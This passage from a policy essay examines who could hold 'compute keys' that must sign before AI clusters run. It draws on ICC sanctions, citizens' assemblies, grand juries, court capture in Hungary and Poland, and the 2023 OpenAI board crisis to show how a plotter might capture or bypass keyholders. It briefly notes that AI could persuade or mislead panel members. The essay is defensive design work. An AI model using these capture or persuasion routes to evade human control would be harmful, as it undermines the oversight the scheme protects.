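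Such sanctions can make daily life difficult even for people who live in Europe. Khan's bank accounts were closed, and Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, immediately lost the use of her credit cards, according to Newsday. Courthouse News reports that the sanctions also cover a UN expert and Palestinian groups, and that some of the people sanctioned said banks outside the United States had closed their accounts and their children had lost American visas.

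Khan also lost access to his official email and moved to a Swiss provider. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled the account, but its president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court. The court had good reason to worry either way. Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* reports that prosecutors had moved their evidence into systems from American companies, one of which had a five-year, $2.5 million contract for software to store and analyze it. Americans who provide services to a person under sanctions risk up to 20 years in prison, so a cautious supplier may cut off more than the law requires.

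When the court built its digital systems in the 2010s, nobody discussed the nationality of the suppliers. Herman von Hebel, who ran its administration at the time, told Justice Info that the member states' refusal to increase the budget had also harmed the court's computer security. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that the change was seen as mostly symbolic because it involved only 1,800 workstations.

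These measures slowed the court's work but did not stop its investigations. On October 9, 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on the court itself. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that the sanctions cut the court off from American banks and technology companies, and from using dollars. American businesses have six months to end their dealings with it. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading, had told Justice Info that sanctions on the whole institution would "bring things to a halt".

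Europe has a possible defense in its blocking statute, a law that can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option". In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the European Commission to activate it before the grace period ends. The statute could keep a Dutch bank from closing the court's account, but it could not make an American company supply software. Three of the judges are suing the U.S. government to overturn the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

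The court's judges have not given in, but its member states might. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that several diplomats said privately that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member countries could be "clarified". On December 7 the members unanimously set terms for talks with Washington, according to *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026). Members can negotiate without giving in, and a delay would give the court time to find new suppliers. But even if a government cannot make an international organization's officials obey, it can still put pressure on the member states that write their rules.

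A compute keyholder would be stronger than the court in one respect, because sanctions that paralyzed it would also stop the chips that require its signature. Sanctions that paralyze a court stop its cases, which is what the sanctioning government wants. Under Buterin's rule, a country that disabled one of the three bodies would shut down its own clusters within a week, so it would have to frighten the body into signing, replace its leaders, or get the rules changed.

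Suppliers are also a danger because they can spy on keyholders or, as in the Bybit theft, unknowingly show them false information. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and paid for, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied it. An international compute body would need banking, signing devices and software that no single country could cut off or spy on. It would probably also have to test American AI without depending on American AI to run the tests.

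### One body or several

In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, angry about the UN's operation in Congo, proposed replacing the secretary-general with three officials, one each from the Western, communist and neutral countries, who would all have to agree. He later said that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. Most governments thought the proposal would paralyze the UN and rejected it.

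Article 100 of the UN Charter assumes that officials can act independently of their governments, which Khrushchev denied. Giving keys to several bodies reduces reliance on that assumption but brings back the risk of paralysis. We can roughly calculate that risk for Buterin's scheme by supposing that each body manages to sign in 99.9% of weeks and that failures are independent.

| Who must sign each week | Bodies a plotter must control to prevent a shutdown | Refusals that cause a shutdown | Chance of an accidental shutdown in a year |
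|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| All three bodies | 3 | 1 | 14% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 | 0.02% |

Requiring all three signatures makes a pause easy to start, which suits Buterin's purpose. But even with very reliable signers, it would cause an accidental worldwide pause about every seven years. It would also let a country that was behind in AI stop everyone by gaining control of one signing body. Requiring any two of the three looks better for ordinary use, though it would make a justified pause harder to start.

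The last row depends on the failures being independent, and three international bodies may have a lot in common. The UN in New York, the IAEA in Vienna and the OPCW in The Hague have different host governments. But the United States and China are the two largest contributors to the UN's regular budget, at about 22% and 20%, and many other organizations divide their costs similarly. The same governments also sit on these organizations' governing boards, where they can trade a favor in one for a vote in another. A regional organization with different members and its own income would add more protection than another UN agency.

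The IOCCR would give up this protection in return for speed and expertise. A single body could hire enough good engineers to understand what the clusters are doing, while three might compete for the same few people or share one technical office. One solution is for a single organization to inspect the work and for separate bodies to hold the keys, as long as those bodies can also send their own inspectors.

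An international body of either kind would be most useful against the head of a company or government attempting a coup at home. Unlike keys held by allies, it would also give countries outside the alliance some say over a state that sought to dominate them. But a great power would press the body hardest in that case, and if it had a veto, as the permanent members of the Security Council do, the body might never manage to refuse it.

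### The institution or its officials

A key held by an institution stays in place when officials retire, fall ill or go to prison. Member states have also accepted the institution's authority, but not that of any particular employee. But whoever takes over the institution gets the key. If the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had held one in 2002, it would have passed to José Bustani's successor after member states voted to remove him as director-general.

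If named officials hold the key personally, dismissing them does not immediately transfer it, so an official could keep refusing after a hostile vote. But so could an official whom the members had removed for taking bribes. Named officials are also easier to threaten, since a foreign government knows whom to target and could, for instance, have their bank accounts closed. Key holders need not be employees. For example, the internet's root keys rely partly on named volunteers.

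A mixed arrangement seems best. The institution would own the key but divide it among five officials of different nationalities, any three of whom could sign. A new official's share would take effect only after several months, unless the departing official or the scheme's other keyholders agreed to an earlier handover. The delay should be long enough for a tribunal to hear a challenge on an urgent basis. Bustani's case, which was not expedited, took nearly 15 months.

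Like allied states that share a key, the five could hide which of them had signed. A government could still impose sanctions on the whole organization, as the United States has now done to the ICC, but it would have to confront all the member states at once.

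## Could randomly chosen citizens or civil-society groups hold keys?

If a key comes with an office, such as minister, judge or head of an international agency, a plotter can learn years ahead who will hold it and try to influence whoever makes the appointment. Under sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lottery, 12 citizens might share a key for six months. Nobody would know their names before the draw, so a plotter could not bribe them in advance or get an ally appointed. The citizens would also have no public career that a minister could end.

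### The odds of a friendly panel

A lottery can still produce a panel that happens to favor the plotter. Suppose 20% of the population would approve anything a certain leader asked for, and a panel of 12 needs seven votes to use its key. There are 792 ways to fill exactly seven of the seats with the leader's supporters, so the chance of that result is

792 × 0.2⁷ × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33%.

Adding the chances of eight or more brings the total to about 0.4%, or one draw in 250.

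| Panel and votes needed | Faction of 20% wins enough seats | Faction of 40% wins enough seats |
|---|---|---|
| 12 members, 7 votes | 0.4% | 16% |
| 24 members, 13 votes | 0.02% | 11% |
| 100 members, 51 votes | Less than one in a billion | 1.7% |
| 12 members, 9 votes | 0.006% | 1.5% |

Doubling the panel to 24 members almost eliminates the small faction's chance of controlling it but does little to reduce the chance for a faction with 40% of voters, and many leaders have that much loyal support. Requiring nine votes out of 12 prevents a faction from taking control about as well as having 100 members. But any four members could then block a decision, and the 40% faction would get at least four seats 77% of the time.

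A panel chosen by lottery reflects public opinion, including opinions that are dangerous to other people. If 80% of a country wanted to use AI to dominate a rival, a majority of a 12-person panel would support it in 98% of draws. Giving citizens a key therefore protects best against a plotter who lacks public support, such as a company chief, and hardly at all against a government whose public agrees with it.

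The risk also grows if the plotter can try again. If each attempt goes to a new panel, a 40% faction has a 58% chance of getting a friendly panel within five draws. A refused request should go back to the same panel, or at least not to a new one unless the facts have changed.

### Why organizers can't just draw names

These figures assume that everyone selected agrees to serve. But usually only 2% to 5% of people invited to a citizens' assembly accept, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more often than others, so organizers set quotas for age, sex, education and other traits, then use software to draw a panel that meets them all.

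Older software looked for any panel that met the quotas, which left some volunteers with almost no chance of a seat. Flanigan and colleagues wrote a program, LEXIMIN, that builds a collection of panels that meet the quotas. It gives each panel a probability so that the volunteer with the worst chance has the best chance possible, then does the same for the next worst, and so on. It then draws one panel using those probabilities. In one assembly with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%. The older program gave the unluckiest volunteer at most 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. Chances are still unequal because meeting the quotas requires better odds for people from groups that rarely volunteer, and this gives people a reason to lie about which group they belong to.

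LEXIMIN's drawback for keyholding is that it chooses from a small number of possible panels, so some volunteers may nearly always be drawn together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes a program that chooses with equal probability among all the panels that meet the quotas. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. The paper notes that an unpredictable result makes bribery harder, though individual volunteers' chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN. Protection against bribery is probably worth that loss of equality when choosing a key panel.

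Neither program can correct for a faction whose members volunteer at a higher rate than everyone else. Suppose the leader's supporters are 20% of the population, and 10% of them accept an invitation to serve, compared with 3% of other people. They would then make up 45% of the volunteers, and their chance of getting at least seven of the 12 seats would rise from 0.4% to 27%. Quotas for age and education would barely change this. Organizers could add a quota for political views, though people can misreport theirs, or make service compulsory, as many countries do for juries. Compulsory service seems better for a panel with this much power.

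Whoever runs the lottery could also rig it. In 2018 Ireland's citizens' assembly discovered that a recruiter at its polling company had filled seven places through personal contacts instead of at random. The recruiter seems to have done this to save effort, but someone plotting to control the keys could do the same. Organizers of an assembly in Michigan guarded against this by numbering 1,000 possible panels and using lottery machines to draw the three digits of the chosen panel live. Flanigan and colleagues, who helped, say each volunteer could check how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

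### What citizens' assemblies have achieved

Ireland has the best-known record with citizens' assemblies. Its constitutional convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, and recommended a referendum on same-sex marriage. A later assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, recommended legalizing abortion. Voters approved both changes, in 2015 and 2018. In 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments on family and care, which were based on another assembly's proposals but used wording the government had changed.

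The closest thing to a permanent panel is in East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people. Its parliament set up a citizens' council in 2019. The council's 24 members are drawn by lot from people who have served on a temporary citizens' assembly. The council chooses topics for new assemblies and checks what politicians do with their recommendations (Carnegie UK, *The Ostbelgien Model*, 2026). It replaces a third of its members after each assembly, so a plotter who had won over 13 of the 24 would lose four or five of them at the next rotation.

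Politicians have taken the assemblies fairly seriously. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, though that count includes some that parliament modified. An assembly also proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, and a total ban came into force in 2025. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) write in *The Ostbelgien Model* that some early recommendations were too vague to become law or described things that already existed to some degree.

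The council has also lost some of its independence. At least one topic must now come from the body that sets parliament's agenda, and Velghe and colleagues want the extent of this control monitored. Parliament sensibly wanted citizens' advice on laws it was about to consider, but the change shows how easily an elected body can rewrite the rules of a citizens' panel it created.

Citizens have also deliberated about AI itself. In 2025 a Swiss university center invited people from 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and brought together 40 of them. They made 20 proposals about privacy, transparency and human control. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* offers these to policymakers as a "compass", but no government had to respond. A European Union panel of about 150 citizens discussed threats to democracy, including technology, for three months. It finished on November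 21, 2026, with 23 recommendations, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). The European Commission says it will use them, but it has had only two weeks to do so.

Other panels have only been proposed. An Irish parliamentary committee has asked for a citizens' assembly on AI in two successive reports, most recently in June (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent one.

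AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a test model on them. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard one. But she points out that a small internal team, with a few outside experts, wrote the principles Anthropic published for its models in January 2026.

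All these bodies only gave advice, so nobody had much to gain by capturing them. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Country report Belgium* (2024) explains that Belgian law requires elected representatives to make the final decision. The record shows that ordinary people can do careful work on difficult subjects, but it gives little evidence of how they would behave if they held real power and a determined plotter were targeting them.

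### Grand juries, which can really refuse

Americans chosen at random already hold something like a key when they serve on a federal grand jury, because prosecutors normally need its approval to charge someone with a serious crime. A grand jury has 16 to 23 members, and 12 must agree, according to an NBC report quoted by Political Wire (2026). Blocking a charge therefore takes five refusals on a 16-member jury and 12 on a 23-member jury.

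For decades, grand juries almost never refused to indict. In fiscal year 2016, prosecutors sought charges against 69,451 felony defendants, and grand juries turned them down in six cases (The Pulse of NH's *DOJ has faced uphill battle securing indictments against some administration opponents*). This looks like a rubber stamp, although prosecutors may have brought strong cases.

Then grand juries began refusing politically charged requests. In February 2026 one declined to charge six Democratic members of Congress who had made a video reminding soldiers that they must disobey unlawful orders (JURIST's *Grand jury declines to indict US lawmakers over ‘illegal orders’ video* (2026)). President Trump had demanded the lawmakers' arrest. In October another grand jury refused to charge Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who had testified against him (Reason's *The failed indictment of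 Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026)). CREW, a watchdog group, counted at least 18 refusals in the year and a half before September 2026. There were 23 in 2007 alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026). But many refusals stay secret, and the recent ones include cases the president personally wanted.

The jurors' refusal to approve charges is the best evidence that a citizens' key could work against a head of government. They refused even though they heard only the government's side and the standard for approving a charge is low, and the president had no way to dismiss them.

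But the government has found ways around grand juries. After one refused to charge a man who had thrown a sandwich at a federal agent, prosecutors filed a lesser charge that didn't need its approval (CBS News). In October 2026, prosecutors charged two former FBI officials through a criminal complaint, so they didn't have to present the case to a grand jury at that stage. A judge dismissed the charges within days, according to Raw Story's *‘Troubling signal’ flagged after Trump DOJ dodges grand jury* (2026).

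Prosecutors can also try again, or change who presents the case. In 2025 Trump pushed out a prosecutor who had not charged New York's attorney general, Letitia James. The replacement, a former personal lawyer of Trump's, presented the case herself and got an indictment (ABA Journal). A judge threw it out because her appointment was unlawful, and grand jurors later refused to re-indict James. Citizens drawn from the same state gave different answers to similar requests, so it matters who presents a request and how often.

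### Who briefs the citizens

Most citizens know little about AI clusters. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept, but not to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialized knowledge. Some details of an incident may also be too dangerous to share with an assembly.

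This is a good argument against asking citizens whether a piece of code is safe, but judging a possible power grab often depends on simpler questions, such as who will give the model its instructions and why its safeguards must be off. Trial juries already decide complicated fraud cases after hearing from experts who disagree. Citizens holding keys could likewise refuse a request if the applicant gave evasive answers.

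The greater danger is that the people who explain the request will decide the outcome. American prosecutors choose the evidence a grand jury sees, act as its legal adviser and draft the charges, as CREW points out. France's 150-citizen climate convention of 2019 and 2020 also depended heavily on its organizers. The prime minister named the two co-chairs of the committee that set its agenda, and they appointed 13 others. Citizens had only two rotating seats on the committee, according to *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*. Three independent guarantors watched for bias but did not run the process.

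East Belgium gives citizens more control by letting each assembly settle the wording of its question and choose which experts to hear. A panel holding keys could have the same rights, along with an advocate to argue against every request. It would also need its own inspectors at the data center, so that its members don't all depend on one description of what they are approving, as the Bybit signers did.

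AI could mislead panel members more subtly. In a 2025 experiment with 900 people, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a few personal details about its opponent, was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where one side did better. Newer models are much more capable, and a plotter could prepare a separate argument for each panel member. Even a supposedly neutral assistant could push everyone the same way. Landemore cites a comparison of 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries, in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's.

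The simplest defense is to keep the members' identities secret and have them hear witnesses in person, without phones. These measures don't help if a persuasive AI has spent years influencing the whole population before the members are drawn.

### Threats, dropouts and delay

Choosing keyholders by lottery hides their identities only until someone learns their names. Georgia publishes grand jurors' names on its indictments. After a grand jury there charged Donald Trump in 2023, anonymous users posted addresses and other personal details of at least 23 jurors online, according to NCJA's *23 Georgia grand jurors in Trump case doxed, DA seeks protection*. CNN's *Purported names, photos and addresses of Fulton County grand jurors circulate online* reports that some people called for violence against the jurors.

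Federal grand jurors stay anonymous, which may have made it easier for them to refuse the president. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a bribe, and a government that runs the lottery knows all the keyholders' names. A court or an international body could keep the list instead. Short terms also help, because a plotter who discovers the names has less time to use them.

Some members will still quit, fall ill or give in to threats. If a panel needs nine votes out of 12, four absences would stop all work. Organizers of citizens' assemblies already choose alternates, and *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to pick them well. For a panel that holds a key, drawing an entire reserve panel in secret would be safer. If the original members lost contact or reported threats, the reserve could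 take over after a short delay, provided the other keyholders confirmed what had happened. Without that confirmation, a plotter could remove an honest panel by threatening its members.

Citizens' assemblies are slow. East Belgium plans about one a year, and France's convention met for seven weekends over nine months. Landemore doubts there is time for a full global process on AI and suggests starting with a quick online consultation, then adding slower meetings. But most of the delay comes from recruiting people and teaching them the subject, which a standing panel would do in advance. A federal grand jury can sit for 18 months and decide many cases. A panel that met every week would be fast enough for large training runs, but not for emergencies.

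### Seats for civil society

A human rights group, a trade union or a consumer organization would bring more experience than a random panel. Some of these groups have spent decades standing up to governments. Because they are lasting organizations, they can also remember what an applicant promised two years ago.

Citizens can be chosen by lottery, but someone has to decide which civil-society groups deserve keys. If the government decides, it can pick groups friendly to it. If several governments share the choice, one of them can still delay a group it dislikes. At the United Nations, a committee of 19 states recommends which groups get formal access to meetings. It kept a network that campaigns against caste discrimination waiting for about 15 years, largely because of objections from India.

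Civil-society groups could choose their own representatives instead. Anyone can ask to become a partner of the Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition that wants citizens to have a place in international AI governance. Open applications suit a campaign, but if the electorate for keyholders were equally open, a company or government could fill it with dozens of friendly organizations. Admission rules, such as requiring ten years of activity and published accounts, would help, but someone would have to apply them.

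It is also hard to say whom a civil-society group represents. A union's members can vote out its leaders, while a small advocacy group may answer only to its board and donors. Either might be an excellent keyholder, but neither could claim to represent the whole public.

Money is the easiest way to put pressure on civil-society groups. Much nonprofit work on AI safety has depended on one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The groups it supports may hesitate to displease it even if it never threatens them. An endowment that pays for the keyholder's work regardless of what the keyholder decides would reduce this problem.

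A government could coerce civil-society groups that hold keys. Azerbaijan belonged to an international scheme in which officials, companies and civil society jointly check payments for oil and minerals. The scheme lets civil society choose its own representatives, but in 2014 Azerbaijan froze the bank accounts of several organizations and prosecuted activists. The scheme suspended Azerbaijan in 2017, and Azerbaijan left. A group based abroad would be harder to coerce, but its staff and donors in the country would still be exposed.

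Civil-society groups may therefore be more useful for informing citizens than for holding keys. Several groups, each with its own experts, could question the applicant in front of the panel. A plotter who bought one of these groups could use it to argue their case, but would not gain a vote.

### Every request or only the rules

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, to help set the pace of AI development. Xiyue would have assemblies set limits before an emergency and judge afterwards whether officials respected them. In a key scheme, citizens with this role would approve the standing rules, such as which model configurations may run and which safeguards must stay on. They would leave other keyholders to apply those rules and sign for individual jobs.

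A panel that only approves rules can take its time and have 100 members or more, which makes a majority friendly to a plotter less likely. Officials can also explain a general rule to the panel without revealing military secrets. But the panel can't stop a plotter whose work toward a coup fits a permitted category. It also depends on officials to interpret the rules, and those officials may be easier to capture than the citizens.

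A panel that decides each request can consider who is asking and whether their answers make sense. The grand juries' refusals were also judgments about individual cases, since the laws they applied had not changed. But panel members must see sensitive details, sometimes at short notice, and may stop paying attention after many harmless requests.

A large assembly and a standing panel of 24 could share the work. The assembly could meet once a year to approve the rules, and any change that weakened them would need its agreement. The panel would consider only requests for exceptions, such as running a model without its safeguards or giving one official sole command of it. There should be few enough of these requests for the members to take each one seriously.

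## How do independent bodies lose their independence, and which appointment rules slow it?

Except for citizens drawn by lot, almost all keyholders are appointed, and whoever appoints their successors can eventually gain control of the keys. Governments that took over independent courts and agencies have mostly done it by changing who sat on them. Appointment rules can't prevent this, but they can make it take longer than a plotter is likely to have.

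### One new keyholder a year

Suppose seven people each hold a key for seven years, one term ends every year, and a job needs four signatures. None of the seven owes anything to the people who will fill the next vacancies. The table shows how many keys pass to a single appointer, or to three appointers (A, B and C) who take turns.

| Years | One appointer | A, B and C in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
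| 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 4, enough to approve a job | 2, 1, 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 3, 2, 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 2, 3, 2 |

A single appointer controls four keys after four years, the length of an American presidential term. If three appointers take turns, none of them ever controls more than three keys, which is too few to approve a job alone or to block one, since blocking takes four refusals.

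Two appointers who work together get four keys after five or six years, depending on whose turn comes first. Taking turns therefore helps only if the appointers are independent of each other. If a president is one appointer and a court full of the president's judges is another, the president in effect has two turns out of three.

An appointer who can also dismiss keyholders early doesn't have to wait at all, and could replace four of them in an afternoon.

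Some keyholders will also leave early. If each has a 10% chance every year of dying, resigning or taking another job, a single appointer who fills all vacancies has a 24% chance of controlling four keys after two years and a 72% chance after three.

The board of the U.S. central bank, the Federal Reserve, is built much like this example. It has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, whom the president can remove only "for cause", as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains. A seat is scheduled to open every two years, so a president should need eight years to fill four. But by August 2025, President Trump had appointed two of the sitting governors in his first term, and another governor had just resigned, giving him a third seat to fill. He tried to dismiss Lisa Cook that month, which would have let him fill a fourth.

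### Adding judges and retiring them early

Fidesz, the Hungarian party led by Viktor Orbán, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010, enough to change the constitution. Until then, a committee with one member from each party had nominated judges to the Constitutional Court, so a government needed some opposition support. Fidesz gave itself control of the committee that year and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 in 2011. By 2013, Fidesz alone had chosen most of the court's judges.

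Hungary's government also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, starting in January 2012. About a tenth of the country's judges had to leave, including many court presidents. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in November 2012 that this was unlawful age discrimination, and Hungary raised the age again. But by then others had filled the senior posts, and many of the retired judges took compensation instead of returning.

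Poland's Law and Justice party won the October 2015 election but lacked the majority needed to change the constitution. The outgoing parliament had just chosen five new members for the Constitutional Tribunal, two for seats that were not yet empty. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the new government, refused to swear any of them in. The new parliament chose five others, and Duda swore in four of them overnight, hours before the tribunal ruled that three of the original choices were valid. The government ignored that ruling and controlled the tribunal within about a year.

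In 2018 Poland copied Hungary's other method and lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. This would have removed 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, who kept coming to work. In October, less than four months after the change took effect, the EU court ordered Poland to suspend the law, this time without waiting for a final judgment, and Poland let the judges return. The legal arguments were similar in the two countries, but the Polish judges got their jobs back largely because the order came so quickly.

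Voters or a leader's own party can also stop such a plan. In February 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the U.S. Supreme Court, which had struck down parts of his economic program. The Senate blocked the plan in July, even though his party had a huge majority there. But Roosevelt stayed in office, and by early 1940 he had appointed five of the nine justices through ordinary vacancies.

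The same shortcuts would work on keyholders. In the example with seven keys, an appointer who has filled two seats after two years could add two more, fill them and reach the threshold at once. A retirement age could remove older keyholders who resist the appointer. The simplest protection is to delay any change to the number of seats, the length of terms or the conditions for serving until every current keyholder's term has ended. The chips would have to enforce this rule, because Hungary and Poland both made their changes by passing laws.

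### Dismissing people whom the law protects

Rules about how to dismiss an official offer weak protection if the president may do it for any reason. On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse inside government departments. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he had done neither. In September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but she didn't reinstate the inspectors because the president could then give notice and dismiss them again.

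Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, seemed to have stronger protection, because since 1914 the law had let presidents dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter anyway and told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A lower court ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order, so she was out of office while the judges decided.

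On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and overturned a precedent from 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent agencies have existed since 1887. The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of other commissions at will too.

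Lisa Cook won her case on the same day, by five votes to four. Trump had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Federal Reserve, and argued that no court could review his decision to remove her. The court rejected that argument. It held that a governor must get notice and a chance to answer the charges, and that judges can keep the governor in office while they consider the case (Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026)). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that accepting the government's position would turn her protection into "at-will employment" (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026)).

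The court did not decide whether the accusation was true or serious enough. The White House then set up a committee to give Cook the hearing she had not received, and both sides asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit for it (Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026)). Her lawyer objected that one committee member, Kevin Hassett, had prejudged the case. The committee moved the hearing from November 5 to December 14 (EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026)). Cook has declined to attend and calls the outcome predetermined (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)).

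Cook may still lose her seat, but she has kept it for more than a year since Trump tried to dismiss her. If both women had held compute keys, someone else, or nobody, would have held Slaughter's throughout her lawsuit.

Members of an American commission that held a key would probably be in the same legal position as Slaughter. The Congressional Research Service quotes the court's view that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and refusing a company permission to run its chips seems to fit that description. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because it saw the Fed as the successor of the national banks that early Congresses created, but a compute commission would have no such predecessor.

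Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Most such commissions reserve some seats for the opposition party, so a supermajority would need at least one opposition vote. The Congressional Research Service warns that these rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. That is partly an advantage if the commission holds a key needed to start dangerous work. A president could dismiss the opposition members, but the commission then couldn't use its key.

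### Leaving seats empty

An appointer who cannot fill a body with allies may be able to stop it from working. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had seven judges, and each appeal needed three. Every WTO member state had to agree to each appointment, so any state could block one. From 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments, arguing that the judges had exceeded their powers. In December 2019 two terms ended, leaving only one judge. Since then, governments that lose trade cases have often been able to escape the result by appealing, because the Appellate Body can't hear the appeals.

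The effect of empty seats on a key scheme depends on how many approvals it requires. If approval needs a majority of the keyholders in office, an appointer who leaves four of seven seats empty can approve a job with two allies among the remaining three. If approval always needs four signatures, the same vacancies stop all work. The fixed number is much safer against a power grab, but it lets anyone who can delay appointments halt the cluster. The scheme therefore needs an appointment process that no single party can stall.

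In Poland, for example, the lower house of parliament chooses the ombudsman, who defends citizens' rights against the state, but the Senate must agree. The term of Adam Bodnar, an ombudsman who often criticized the government, ended in September 2020. The opposition narrowly controlled the Senate, so the government couldn't appoint a loyalist, and the law kept Bodnar in office until the two chambers agreed on a successor. In April 2021 the captured Constitutional Tribunal ruled that he couldn't stay on after his term. But the government still needed a candidate the Senate would accept, and in July it settled for Marcin Wiącek, an independent law professor with opposition support.

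Keeping the old keyholder in place until a successor is agreed removes much of the reward for delay, provided that keyholder is honest. Otherwise, the side allied with the keyholder gains from delay instead, because it can keep its ally in place by blocking agreement.

Germany chose a different remedy after watching what happened in Hungary and Poland. In December 2024 its parliament wrote the Federal Constitutional Court's 16 seats and single 12-year terms into the constitution, where one party can't easily change them. If the chamber responsible for an appointment fails to make it in time, the other chamber can make it instead. But the rule that judges need two-thirds of the votes remains in ordinary law, so a simple majority could still repeal it.

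Designers could have each appointer name a deputy at the start of the term, who would take over if the keyholder left early. The deputy would serve only until the term's normal end, so the date of the next appointment would not change and nobody would gain an extra appointment by driving a keyholder out. A plotter might find the deputy easier to win over, so the deputy should have to pass the same checks as the keyholder.

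### Cutting the money

In May 2014 Australia's government announced that it would abolish the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which handles privacy complaints and disputes over access to government documents. The Senate never passed the bill, but the government had already cut much of the office's funding. By the end of the year the office had closed its Canberra branch, and the commissioner, John McMillan, was working from home. The government dropped the plan in 2016, but the office didn't have three separate commissioners again until 2024.

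A keyholder without money for inspectors or technical staff can only refuse everything or sign on trust. Developers and governments would both complain if it refused everything, so it would probably drift into signing on trust. Funding it through a fee on the clusters, fixed in advance for its whole term, would make it harder for a legislature to punish one decision by cutting its budget. The fee must not depend on how many jobs the keyholder approves.

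### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Private oversight of AI companies has mostly depended on corporate boards, and OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal powers. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

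OpenAI's board controlled whether Sam Altman kept his job as chief executive, but not the things that made the company valuable. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, supplied the computing power and offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares soon at a high price, which a collapse would have prevented. The board gave little public explanation, so outsiders had no strong reason to take its side.

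Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about AI safety. The episode therefore shows little about how a board would fare in a safety dispute, but it is a good test of whether formal control is enough when staff and investors can go elsewhere.

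A compute key would have been harder to ignore than the OpenAI board's vote, because staff who resigned couldn't have taken the locked chips with them. But Microsoft had its own clusters, so if the keys had locked only OpenAI's, the staff could have moved to Microsoft and continued their work. A developer's keyholders therefore also need keys to the clusters that its employees could easily move to.

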